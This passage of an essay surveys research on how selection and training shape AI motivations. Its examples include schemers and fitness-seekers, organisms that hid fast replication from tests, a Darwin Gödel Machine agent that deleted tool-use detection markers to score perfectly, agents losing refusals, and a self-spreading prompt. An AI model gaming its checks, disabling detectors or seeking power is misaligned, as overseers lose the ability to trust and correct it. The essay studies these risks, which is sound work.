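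More data brings only slow improvement. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They selected the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached. That peak grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only 40%.

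Aouad and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the improvement:

Δ ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the divergence, equal to d² in Gao and colleagues' notation, σ is the standard deviation of true quality, and p is the chance that an answer in the data is relevant to a new question. Like the winner's score in the first table, the limit grows slowly because going from the best of 100 to the best of 10,000 adds much less than going from 1 to 100. Developers can also use the formula to decide when to stop, because once K is about log(pM), moving further from the original model can't raise the limit and may lower the true score.

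The experiments rule out much faster growth, such as a peak proportional to M or √M. They give weaker evidence about the exact form, since log M fitted the results for the smallest proxy almost as well as √(log M). The same pattern appeared when random noise reversed about a third of the judgements.

Neither study included people's actual preferences, so any difference between what human judges approve and what is good for them would add to these effects. Picking answers isn't selection in the biologist's sense, since answers leave no copies, but when a developer uses the same proxy to decide which models to build on, later models can inherit the proxy's errors. Gao and colleagues noted that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy and that their formulas might fail for models that could. In 2026 some agents try to find out how their tests work, so these curves may understate the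 problem.

### Populations that pass an alignment test

Harmful variants can do well on a test without trying to fool anyone. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated a population of AI models, each with a set of "beliefs". Every belief has a true value, positive or negative, and an alignment signal, which is how good it looks on a test. Eicher calls a belief "deceptive", without implying intent, if its value is negative and its signal is positive.

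Each test question activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's score is the average signal of the activated ones. Models with higher scores leave more copies. A parameter β sets how strongly the score affects copying. True value has no effect on copying except through its correlation with the signal, ρ, which represents the quality of the test. If signals and values both follow bell curves centred on zero, the share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

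1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

This is 25% for a useless test, about 17% when ρ is 0.5, and zero for a perfect test.

Selection with a useless test raised the share of deceptive beliefs from 25% to about 35%. The test removed beliefs that looked bad, so those that looked good, whether or not they were, made up more of the population. With a perfect test, no deceptive beliefs remained and the models' true value rose to about 0.40. But test scores ended up between about 0.39 and 0.43 regardless of the test's quality, so a developer watching only the scores couldn't have told a population selected with a perfect test from one selected with a useless test.

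The strength of selection mattered much less. The final deceptive share stayed between 19% and 21% for every value of β that Eicher tried. Stronger selection mainly made the population settle sooner. That makes sense because this version had no mutation. Models could only copy beliefs already in the population, so selection soon ran out of differences to act on.

In another version, Eicher drew beliefs from three clusters. Benign beliefs had high value and a high signal, neutral ones were slightly positive on both, and deceptive ones had negative value and a high signal. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of beliefs, about 32% of the final population was deceptive, meaning that those beliefs had a negative value and a positive signal. That count includes some beliefs from the neutral cluster, so the 32% can't be compared directly with the 10%. When the deceptive cluster supplied 30%,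 the population's average true value ended near zero.

Adding mutation gave selection more variation to act on, and raised the average score at the highest selection strength from 0.70 to 0.96. With mutation, however, the models' average true value was slightly lower under strong selection (−0.083) than under weak selection (−0.058).

Eicher also tried improving the tests:

| Change | Effect on deceptive share | Effect on true value |
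|---|---|---|
| New questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs | Not reported as significant | −0.060 |
| A steadily better correlation between signal and value | −4.4 points | +0.048 (borderline) |
| Both, plus mutation | −8.7 points | +0.122 |

Writing new questions didn't help by itself, but the combination did, without lowering test scores. However, the simulation improves the correlation automatically, whereas real developers would have to discover how to improve it. It also treats beliefs as separate items whose effects add up, so its percentages can't serve as estimates for real models.

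### Faster search for the wrong target

Eicher's models change at random, but many AI systems can generate and test their own improvements. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a lineage that does this with a faulty evaluator. As in the earlier model of rule-following, each individual chooses between two actions, and a lineage grows fastest if it chooses each action as often as the environment rewards it.

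Suppose the environment rewards the first action 60% of the time, and the lineage starts by choosing it 40% of the time. The evaluator wrongly treats 70% as ideal. In each generation the lineage produces n variants, each of which moves towards 70% by a random amount, up to half the remaining distance. The evaluator keeps the variant closest to 70%, and learning then closes another tenth of the gap.

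By Theorem 5 in their paper, the lineage's score from the evaluator improves exactly as fast as it would with a correct target, and improves faster with more variants. With one variant per generation, the lineage typically gets within one percentage point of 70% after about eight generations, and with ten variants after about five. On the way it passes 60%, the best behaviour, so its true performance rises and then falls, much like the gold score in the reward-model experiments.

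The lasting error isn't necessarily worse than the starting point. If the best frequency is p and the lineage uses f, the growth it loses per generation is

p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This loss falls from 0.081 at the initial 40% to 0.023 at the evaluator's 70%, so even a faulty evaluator leaves the lineage better off in this example. If the evaluator's target were 30%, the loss would rise to 0.192 and the lineage would end up worse off than it began. In both cases, more search gets the lineage to the evaluator's target sooner but doesn't change the target. Lo and Zhao give a real example of a coding agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine that got a perfect score by deleting the markers used to detect its mistakes.

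Competition can eventually correct the error in the population as a whole. Suppose a rival lineage chooses the first action 60% of the time but makes up only 1% of the population. Once the other lineage has settled at 70%, the rival needs about 200 generations to reach half the population. If the evaluator's target were 65%, the rival would need about 850 generations, because the other lineage's smaller error would give the rival less of an advantage.

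This correction happens only because copying in the model depends on real outcomes and a better lineage already exists. If developers copy whichever systems the faulty evaluator scores highest, the better lineage gets no advantage from being right and may disappear before anyone notices the mistake.

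## Whether selected systems acquire goals of their own

Everything described so far could happen to AI systems that have no goals. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, careless laboratories spread bad methods without aiming to, and a reward model can score an answer too highly even if the system that produced it had no intent to deceive. But many warnings about AI concern systems that pursue their own goals and work around obstacles.

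In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that these warnings confuse two meanings of "goal". Evolved animals have drives that they can't set aside, that persist across situations and that serve a self they are built to preserve. A goal in an AI system is a narrow target tied to a context, and the system has no self to preserve. Boudry applies the same argument to deception by language models, which learn from human text and can imitate a liar just as they can imitate someone in love. The imitation may be worrying, but Boudry thinks it serves no interest of the system.

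Séb Krier of Google made a similar objection to a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, denying that advanced AI must come as "a unitary entity with drives of its own". The group answered in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) that people who build AI routinely talk about its motivations because doing so is "useful and predictive". The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and aims. The group added that its scenario contains many AIs with different goals. Boudry replies that this misses Krier's point, which was about whether any one system has drives coherent enough to be a single agent.

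Part of this dispute is over what counts as a goal. Current systems probably have none if a goal requires an instinct for self-preservation, but even a chess engine has one if it is enough that describing it as having goals helps predict its behaviour. It is more useful to ask whether a system keeps working towards the same outcome when circumstances change, and across how many kinds of circumstances. A chess engine finds another way to win when its opponent blocks the first, but it can do this only within chess.

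Boudry also points out that a language model does nothing until somebody prompts it, though needing a prompt doesn't limit how long it then continues. A commenter on Boudry's essay objects that agents already pursue goals and that the length of the tasks they can handle is growing fast.

### Three aims with the same score

It is hard to tell what a system is steering towards because different aims can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a company trains coding agents and copies them in proportion to their scores on automated tests. There are three variants:

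- A helper aims to write software that works for the user.
- A score-seeker aims for the highest score.
- A power-seeker aims for long-term influence, and tries to score well because the company releases only agents that do.

| Situation | Helper | Score-seeker | Power-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training task with a sound test | Writes working code | Writes working code | Writes working code |
| Training task with a faulty test | Writes working code and fails | Writes bad code and passes | Writes bad code and passes |
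| Open offer of a high score for sabotage | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses, to be released |
| Unwatched chance to take over servers after release | Ignores it | Ignores it, unless it raises a score | Takes it |

If every test is sound, all three write the same code and get the same score. The covariance between aim and fitness is then zero, so selection does not change the mixture, however long training lasts.

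Suppose each variant starts with a third of the population and 2% of the tests are faulty. Each round, a helper then leaves 98 copies for every 100 left by a score-seeker or a power-seeker. After 50 rounds, helpers make up 15% of the population, and score-seekers and power-seekers make up 42% each.

The company then openly offers a high score for sabotage and discards every agent that accepts. This removes all the score-seekers, but the more dangerous power-seekers now make up a much larger share of the agents, at 73%. The other 27% are helpers.

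These numbers depend heavily on the starting mixture, because selection on behaviour can remove aims that score badly but doesn't separate aims that score equally well. If only one agent in a thousand had started as a power-seeker, with the rest split evenly between the other two variants, power-seekers would have ended up at about 0.5%.

### The behavioral selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applies this reasoning within a single AI system. It treats the system's decisions as the product of many "cognitive patterns", computations that affect its actions. A pattern's influence is how much the system's actions depend on it. One rough way to measure this is to disable the pattern and see how much the probabilities of different actions change. Training strengthens the patterns that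 lead to rewarded behaviour, so a pattern gains influence by causing behaviour that gets it selected.

Some patterns are "motivations", which favour whatever actions the system expects to lead to a particular result. The term describes behaviour and doesn't imply that anything inside the system looks like a desire. Even a tendency to close every bracket in a piece of code counts. The essay describes three classes of motivation that training would favour most:

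**Fitness-seekers** aim for influence after release, or for something that leads directly to it, such as reward. The score-seeker in the example is one.

**Schemers** want something that influence would help them get later, so they seek high scores as a means. The power-seeker is one.

**Kludges** are collections of narrower motivations that together earn a high reward, such as wanting to pass tests when there are any and to please the user when there is one.

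Training usually favours other motivations more strongly than the ones developers intend, because a system can often score higher by departing from what developers want, as with the faulty tests. The intended motivations could still survive, since training rarely pushes behaviour all the way to the optimum. Many models finish training without exploiting every flaw in their scoring because they never tried the behaviour that would have exploited it.

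Boudry's narrow, context-bound targets are much like a kludge, so under the model, part of the dispute depends on how systems are trained. A kludge does badly in unfamiliar training environments, where its narrow motivations don't apply. A system that also has a general aim, and can work out what serves it, will do better there, so training on varied tasks should strengthen general aims. But if developers use only a few kinds of scoring, a few narrow motivations may be enough to do well.

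Existing models provide some evidence that goals can depend on context. The essay mentions an experimental model from Anthropic that cheated on coding tasks but behaved well in conversation. It also reports that Claude 3 Opus schemed to protect animal welfare in some contexts and its own harmlessness in others, and rarely schemed otherwise. Claude 3 Opus's behavior suggests that a system could scheme without a single overriding goal, though a system that cared about both values all the time might behave the same way.

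All three classes can score equally well, so deciding between them requires other considerations. The essay calls these considerations priors, by analogy with Bayesian statistics, where a conclusion depends on both the new evidence and what seemed likely beforehand.

| Consideration | What it favours |
|---|---|
| One general motivation may take fewer parameters to represent than many narrow ones | Fitness-seekers and schemers |
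| Many different long-term aims would lead to scheming | Schemers |
| Reasoning about distant aims takes time | Kludges most, schemers least |
| Aims that never affect behaviour in training may waste away | Fitness-seekers |
| Human text and developers' written principles make intended motivations familiar | Intended motivations |

Nobody has measured how much weight each deserves, so the model tells us which motivations to look for but not which are most likely.

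The behavioral selection model also leaves out potentially major sources of motivation. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a May 2026 follow-up, says that systems' own reflection might be the main cause of their motivations. It adds that much human motivation comes from culture rather than from selection among our ancestors, and predicts the same for AI systems once they can share memories and remain coherent over long periods. If so, an inspection at release could miss motivations that develop later.

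### Telling motivations apart

The UK's AI Security Institute points out that alarming behaviour often has a harmless explanation. A model might delete important files because its instructions conflict or it has misunderstood them. The institute therefore varies the model's environment to find which features make unsanctioned behaviour more likely.

This approach could help test Boudry's claim about deception. If a model is only imitating human text, it should deceive more often when the situation resembles a story about a deceiver, even if deception gains it nothing. If deception serves an aim, it should become more common as the gain increases and disappear when honesty works better. Both explanations could be partly true.

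Without such tests, the same incidents can seem to support opposite theories. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superhuman AI would kill everyone, cite cases of blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and extreme flattery as evidence that AI has "alien drives". *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that none of these cases supports the theory. At least the flattery can be explained without alien drives, because users reward it.

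*From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* recommends two further kinds of evidence. These are studies of the model's internal mechanisms, which may differ even when behaviour is similar, and experiments in which competing motivations would lead to different behaviour. The open offer of a high score for sabotage is one such experiment. It distinguishes score-seekers from the rest, but distinguishing helpers from power-seekers would require a chance to gain power that the agent believes is real, which is hard to stage if the agent suspects a test.

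Whether selected systems acquire goals of their own affects what developers should do. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests giving systems what they want when doing so takes few resources. If a system wants a high score from a grader, developers could give it one, which would remove its reason to cheat. That might work for a system that seeks high scores, but one that seeks power would still want influence.

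### How bad misdirected goals have been so far

Experiments with small agents have shown goal misgeneralisation, in which training produces an aim that works in training but fails elsewhere. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) discusses two examples from 2022. Langosco di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys. When placed where keys were plentiful, it collected keys and ignored the chests. In an experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent learned to harvest trees where there were many of them. In new environments it still chopped as fast as it could, and it destroyed the forest.

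In the chest experiment, the reward was reasonable, but collecting keys and opening chests went together so closely in training that the agent learned to value the keys themselves. The reward itself was wrong in another case Thorstad mentions, where an agent rewarded for having few visibly dry tomato plants learned to put a bucket over its head.

Thorstad, a philosopher, accepts that such failures happen but denies that they support predictions of catastrophe. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. Catastrophe requires a system that gives far too little weight to humanity's disempowerment, or that values something else enough to outweigh it. Thorstad finds no known case of misgeneralisation that comes close to this, and notes that many examples involve very simple systems. Broad training should also make such errors rarer,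 much as it does in people.

The point about severity is correct. A severe case need not itself be a catastrophe, because researchers could find a severe aim in a system too weak or too well contained to act on it. The absence of such a finding is therefore some evidence against the catastrophic argument, but not very strong evidence, because the methods for identifying aims are so poor.

Thorstad's evidence from language models is weaker. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, whether it would give every living person tumours in order to cure cancer quickly, and it said no and gave sensible reasons. But the helper, the score-seeker and the power-seeker would all give that answer. A system can also understand a rule without following it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face could surely have explained why people shouldn't break into other companies' computers. That incident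 was much more serious than hoarding keys in a game, though far short of disempowering humanity.

### Instrumental convergence

The best-known argument that AI systems will seek power is the instrumental convergence thesis. It says that some things, such as survival and resources, help with almost any goal, so intelligent agents will tend to pursue them. This argument doesn't depend on evolution. In Quillette, Boudry quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Boudry regards the thesis as contested and thinks natural selection is a better established way to produce selfish creatures.

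Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

1. Certain things, such as power, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. They would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The first claim doesn't imply the second, because agents usually have several goals. Thorstad could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of arrest, because he also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. The third claim is stronger still, since most people want some money and influence but very few want to rule the world.

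Some researchers have tried to prove that power-seeking is the norm. A theorem published in 2021 by Alexander Turner and colleagues defines the power an agent has in a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward the agent gets in that state, V\*(s) is the greatest total reward it can get from then on, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards. E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have.

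Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent that shuts down stays in one state forever, and its power is 0.5, the average value of one such number. An agent in a hallway leading to three rooms, and able to stay in any of them, has a power of 0.75, the average value of the highest of three such numbers. A very patient agent would choose to shut down only if that state had the highest reward of the four, which happens one time in four. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that states with more options give an agent at least as much power under most ways of shuffling its rewards.

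Thorstad replies with an example called Dreamland, which replaces the shutdown state with a set of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, that an agent can move between but never leave. If there are nine of them, the highest reward is in Dreamland nine times out of twelve, so most patient agents would go there. A sensible agent would presumably see that these states are much the same and value them alike. If so, we can infer little from the number of states on each side about whether it would resist shutdown.

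Thorstad also objects that real agents don't get their values at random. There are many more ways to harm an old woman than to help her across the street, but most people who help her didn't come to prefer helping by luck. The same objection applies to the argument that many possible long-term aims lead to scheming, because training may be unlikely to produce any of those aims, however many there are.

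These are strong objections to treating the theorem as a prediction about trained systems, but they don't apply to the evolutionary argument, which doesn't depend on what most possible agents would want. The hard-to-switch-off systems that Hendrycks describes could become common even if they were rare at first and none of them reasoned about survival.

### Many values instead of one goal

Heylighen also rejects instrumental convergence, arguing that evolution doesn't produce creatures with a single overriding goal. Animals have instead evolved what Heylighen calls "vicarious selectors", internal substitutes for natural selection that correct mistakes before they become fatal. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. Later selectors work further ahead, as when someone imagines the pain of stepping into a thorn bush and walks around it.

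These selectors often conflict, and nothing adds them up into a single score. An animal approaching food may ignore its fear until a twig cracks, and then run. Heylighen thinks such conflicts help prevent extreme behaviour, because each concern is limited by the others. Language models learn a similar mixture of values from human writing, so a model that designs a paperclip factory won't propose using people as raw material.

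Heylighen adds that an agent with one overriding goal couldn't function in the real world, because it would have too many possibilities to consider. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, allows around 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences. No agent can examine every possibility, but it doesn't follow that an agent with one goal must be ineffective. Chess engines pursue a single goal without examining every sequence, and they beat the best human players. The real world is far more complicated than chess, but an agent would need only a good enough plan.

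The point about conflicting values is more convincing, and it counts against stories in which a machine sacrifices everything to one trivial aim. But a mixture of values prevents harm only if some of those values oppose the harm strongly enough. Heylighen says that selection gave animals drives for dominance, and the would-be Roman emperors he cites schemed against their rivals even though they also had many values. Later training could also weaken the restraining values a model learned from human text if those values lower its score.

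### Which dangers require goals

Arguments about AI risk differ in how much they assume about goals:

| Danger | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Flattery spreads from one model to the next | A heritable behaviour that users rate highly |
| Systems become hard to switch off | Heritable differences in how long systems stay in use |
| A self-copying program uses up computing power | Heritable copying and access to computers |
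| A system behaves well until release, then seeks power | An aim that lasts beyond training, and some awareness of being in training |
| AI permanently disempowers humanity as a means to something else | A long-term aim that outweighs human welfare |

The first three dangers require only behaviour that spreads. Boudry accepts this kind of danger, writing that a virus "may not 'want' to kill you" but can still do great damage. Müller and colleagues expect selfish replication to produce cheating and parasitism even in very simple systems, so these don't require goals either. Even if AI has no real goals, then, much of the evolutionary warning still applies. Thorstad's and Heylighen's objections apply mainly to the last two dangers, which do depend on goals.

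Goals would still make a spreading system more dangerous, because they would help it deal with obstacles its ancestors never met. If a new filter blocks a simple virus, the virus can't spread until a variant arises that happens to get through, whereas a system pursuing a goal can try another route within hours.

But the goal needn't be the system's own, since an agent can pursue a user's goal with great ingenuity. Suppose someone writes a prompt telling an agent to copy the prompt to every other agent it can reach. The prompt is heritable, and each agent that follows it could use all its skill to find new ways of spreading it, even though none of the agents had any goals before receiving it.

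## What happened when programs and AI agents were evolved

Researchers were evolving programs long before language models existed, and those programs had no goals. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of such experiments and distinguishes two kinds. In the first, which includes most engineering work, a researcher writes a score that determines which programs breed. In the second, there is no score, and programs compete for memory and processor time. The first is a small, sealed version of the breeder scenario, and the second of the ecosystem scenario.

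### Parasites in Tierra

The best-known experiment that evolved programs without scoring them is Tierra, which Tom Ray built in 1990. Each organism was a short piece of machine code that copied itself. Copying was faulty, so offspring often differed from their parents, and the system killed off the oldest programs and those that made the most errors. Ray set no other criterion for survival. He expected to tinker, perhaps for years, before anything interesting happened, but Tierra produced a complex ecology the first time it ran without crashing.

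Programs in Tierra found the code they needed by searching for a matching pattern, and the search could end in a neighbour's code. A program that had lost its copying instructions could therefore run its neighbour's. These parasites spread because they were shorter and so quicker to copy. An arms race followed, in which hosts evolved resistance through patterns that no longer matched the ones parasites searched for. Hyper-parasites that captured the parasites' processor time and cooperators that ran some of each other's code evolved later. Cheaters then exploited the cooperators.

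The parasites evolved without being designed, in a world where Ray let one program run another's code and chose instructions that would survive mutation. Most computers have neither feature. Tierra is good evidence that parasitism follows quickly from self-copying where the environment permits it, but it doesn't show how often real networks would permit it.

### Organisms that played dead

Charles Ofria wanted to use Avida, a similar system, to study how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates, so he tried to stop them from getting any faster at reproducing. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured how fast the mutant replicated in a separate test environment, and eliminated the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to rise.

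The test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop replicating, so they looked harmless in the test and replicated quickly everywhere else. Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the real ones. That helped, but some organisms began to randomly skip the tasks that sped up their replication. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. It was tested only when a mutation occurred, but the benefit of passing lasted as long as its lineage did. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates in the real environment and removing any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

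Ofria's organisms meet Boudry's conditions for Darwinian deception, since their deception was heritable, helped them reproduce and spread over many generations. It also fooled Ofria while he was actively trying to remove them, even though the organisms were not aware of being tested. But he noticed the deception because he was also measuring the trait outside the test, and he managed to overcome it.

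Small robots have evolved to deceive each other. In an experiment by Mitri and colleagues, robots with blue lights scored points for finding food and avoiding poison. Under conditions that favoured altruism, they evolved to light up after reaching the food. In some cases, once robots had come to treat blue light as a sign of food, their competitors evolved to light up at the poison.

Selecting programs by score also produced shortcuts. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software, breeds new candidate repairs from those that pass the most tests. When used to fix a number-sorting program, it produced one that always returned an empty list, which the tests accepted because nothing in an empty list is out of order. In another case, one candidate deleted the files containing the correct answers, which caused the scoring program to give every candidate a perfect score.

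Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising anecdotes and chose 32 from 90 submissions. The collection shows that such surprises happen and what form they take, but we can't use it to estimate how often.

It also describes a case in which good behaviour survived despite being a disadvantage. In a system called Aevol, digital organisms could secrete a substance that helped their neighbours but lowered their own chances of reproducing. When researchers increased this disadvantage, most populations soon stopped secreting the substance, but a few consistently carried on. In those populations, the genes for secretion often overlapped with genes for metabolism, so a mutation that removed one usually damaged the other. Developers might protect a safety behaviour in a similar way, by making it hard to remove without losing abilities, though nobody has shown how to do this in a language model.

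### Language models as organisms

The ancestor in a typical Avida experiment is about 50 instructions long, so the results may not apply to language models. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) used language models as the organisms, but very small ones, with between about 10,000 and 1.2 million parameters.

The genome in this experiment is the text of a program. A sandbox runs the program, which trains a new model only to recite the genome. The sandbox then prompts the new model with "Let there be life!" and uses the model's output as the next genome. Mistakes in the recitation are the mutations. The sandbox never inspects a genome or determines what its offspring will be.

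Hintze's simplest ancestor had a genome of 1,791 bytes. Over three generations, 43 of its 60 offspring were exact copies, a rate of roughly one error per 5,400 bytes. All the errors were fatal, because almost any change to working code breaks it. Hintze then added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the computer ignores, and found a mutation that did no harm. All 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it, as did all 20 offspring of one of them.

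A language model can meet Lewontin's condition of heredity in the strictest sense. Selection improved the models and adapted them to narrow niches, while the parts of the genome that selection didn't act on drifted. This drift matters for safety because selection neither removes nor preserves a cautious habit that doesn't affect how often a system gets copied.

Selection also lowered the mutation rate, and Hintze points out that a language model, unlike any living thing, can reduce its mutation rate to zero. Most mutations are harmful, so accurate copying helps in the short run, but a lineage that copies itself perfectly stops evolving. Lehman and colleagues report the same outcome in digital organisms that could set their own mutation rates. Because copying a file of weights is already exact, this counts against the idea that self-copying AI would automatically evolve quickly. Variation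 would have to come from another source, such as fine-tuning or rewritten prompts.

Hintze also tested one of the smallest pretrained models, with 0.6 billion parameters. It could pass on its genome almost exactly by teaching a new model, but it passed on only part of its knowledge. The teaching took billions of words of text and days of computing, so evolving large models this way is currently impractical.

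### Prompts that live or die in a market

Evolving only the prompt takes much less compute than evolving the model. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) evolved populations of 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to do the same calculation, which involved two multiplications of five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

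In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. For comparison, Pilgrim and colleagues ran populations without money, removing two agents at random each round and copying others at random. They ran each version ten times.

| | Round 1 | Round 25, errors fined | Round 25, tokens charged | Round 25, random removal |
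|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | about 37% | 94% | 10% | 67% |
| Tokens per answer | about 310 | 443 | 160 | 383 |

In the second market, agents that wrote less survived longer, even though wrong answers were not rewarded and agents that write less get long multiplications wrong. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy had a correlation of 0.82 with the number of tokens written. Animal breeders calculate the same effect, called a correlated response, when selection for one trait also changes another.

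The prices explain how strong the pressure was. To break even, an agent needed 80% accuracy in the first market or answers of 100 tokens in the second. At the start, the average agent in either market lost a little over 200 units a round, enough to bankrupt it in the fifth round. By the end, the average agent was gaining about 70 units a round in the first market but still losing 60 in the second. Selection in the second market therefore continued to the end, and in eight of the ten runs every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

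The random populations make this experiment more convincing than most. Their accuracy rose from 38% to 67% without selection, possibly because Claude tended to add careful instructions whenever it reworded a prompt. With only ten runs, the rise could be chance. If it was real, some of the improvement in the first market came from the rewording, and the collapse in the second happened despite it.

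The agents never learned the rules of the market, got no feedback and had no memory, so none of them could have been scheming. The result is also unsurprising, because Pilgrim and colleagues picked two traits already known to go together, and a model asked to multiply large numbers in a few words can be expected to make errors.

Agents have sometimes become more cooperative under selection. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which agents could give resources to each other. In each of ten generations, the half with the most resources survived and advised the new agents that replaced the rest. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o and did not reliably rise among those built on Gemini 1.5. The experiment had no comparison group with randomly chosen survivors, so the changes might have come from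 how each model rewrites advice rather than from which agents survived.

Populations can also become stable. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates users who choose a model and a general attitude for their agents, then copy more successful users. The agents play games in which individual and collective interests conflict, in groups of 4 or 64. Under moderate selection with some mutation, no single type takes over, and the mixture of types fluctuates around a stable point. A population could also be stable with everyone taking more than their share.

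### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) evolved coding agents using benchmarks that programmers take seriously, a less crude criterion than a market price. The system starts with one coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. At each step it picks a parent, favoring agents with higher scores and fewer existing offspring. The parent reads the records of its own benchmark attempts, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its own code. The system tests the new agent and archives it if it can still edit code.

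The agents form a population with heredity and selection, but only the code around the language model evolves, while the model itself stays fixed. After 80 steps, the share of problems solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. One useful change let agents replace a few lines of a file instead of rewriting all of it. Another had them make several attempts and use a model to choose the best.

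Most of this seems to have been real improvement. The best agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot's problems, twice as many as the original agent, though Polyglot was never used for selection. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved code solved 59.5% of SWE-bench problems, while the original code solved 19.0%. Zhang and colleagues monitored the changes and found no sign of harmful behaviour. So selecting on a good proxy can produce much of what people want, including better results on tests that weren't used for selection.

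Zhang and colleagues got a different result when they gave the system a goal that was harder to measure. The underlying model sometimes wrote text that made it look as if it had run a tool, such as a set of tests, when it hadn't. To detect this, they inserted special markers into the record whenever an agent used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, it was faking tool use. They scored agents out of 2 on three tasks and hid the checking code from the agents.

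The agent that Lo and Zhao cite got its perfect score after only two modifications to its lineage. It removed these markers, which its instructions had told it to leave alone, and didn't fix the fault. The best honest agent scored 1.67, partly by deleting fake tool use from its output. If the chance of becoming a parent is proportional to the score, the agent that disabled the detector was about 20% more likely to be chosen than the one that had made progress, other things being equal.

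It isn't clear whether the change was an attempt to cheat. A comment in the altered code describes it as a move to a "structured format", so it could have been a careless cleanup that accidentally stopped the detector from working. Selection rewards such a change equally whether it is deliberate or accidental. Zhang and colleagues found the change by reading the code, and they report that such tricks were more frequent when agents could see how the checks worked.

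### Agents that change through experience

Some studies use "evolution" to mean the way a single agent changes as it gains experience. Most of these experiments involve no population or reproduction, but they are still relevant because they measure how much an agent's behavior can change after its developer has finished testing it.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent work through software problems for three rounds and keep notes on what succeeded. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With access to the notes, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights hadn't changed, so deleting the notes should reverse the effect. Telling the agent to treat the notes as reference material raised refusals only to 66.9%.

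In another of their experiments, a simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, because it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings. A test before release couldn't have caught this habit because it hadn't formed yet.

In one part of the study, Shao and colleagues used a program called AFlow to search for better ways of organising a coding agent's work, and selected the arrangement that scored best on programming problems. The winning arrangement made three attempts at each task and combined them. With this arrangement, the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

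This may have a simple explanation that doesn't require the model itself to have become less safe. If the three attempts were independent and the final step passed over refusals whenever it had an alternative, the agent would refuse only when all three attempts did, which would happen 4.8% of the time (0.363³). Attempts by one model probably aren't fully independent, but the figure is close to what Shao and colleagues measured. They also observed that the final step preferred more detailed answers, including more detailed harmful ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine also developed a similar system of repeated attempts, and because its benchmarks scored only coding, a loss of refusals wouldn't have reduced an agent's chance of having offspring.

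Not all of the study's numbers measure a decline. For instance, agents that built their own tools behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases, but there was no earlier, safer version of the agent to compare them with.

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, gave agents a history of easy mathematics problems before testing them on hard ones. Using a coding tool carried a penalty, which made it wasteful on easy problems but worthwhile on hard ones if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points. After five rounds, a small model trained to use the tool used it on 17% of hard problems, down from 57%, and its accuracy had fallen from 59% to 45%. The accuracy of a version without that training fell less, from 55% to 50%. The agents applied a sensible lesson from easy problems too widely, and "misalignment" is a strong word for that.

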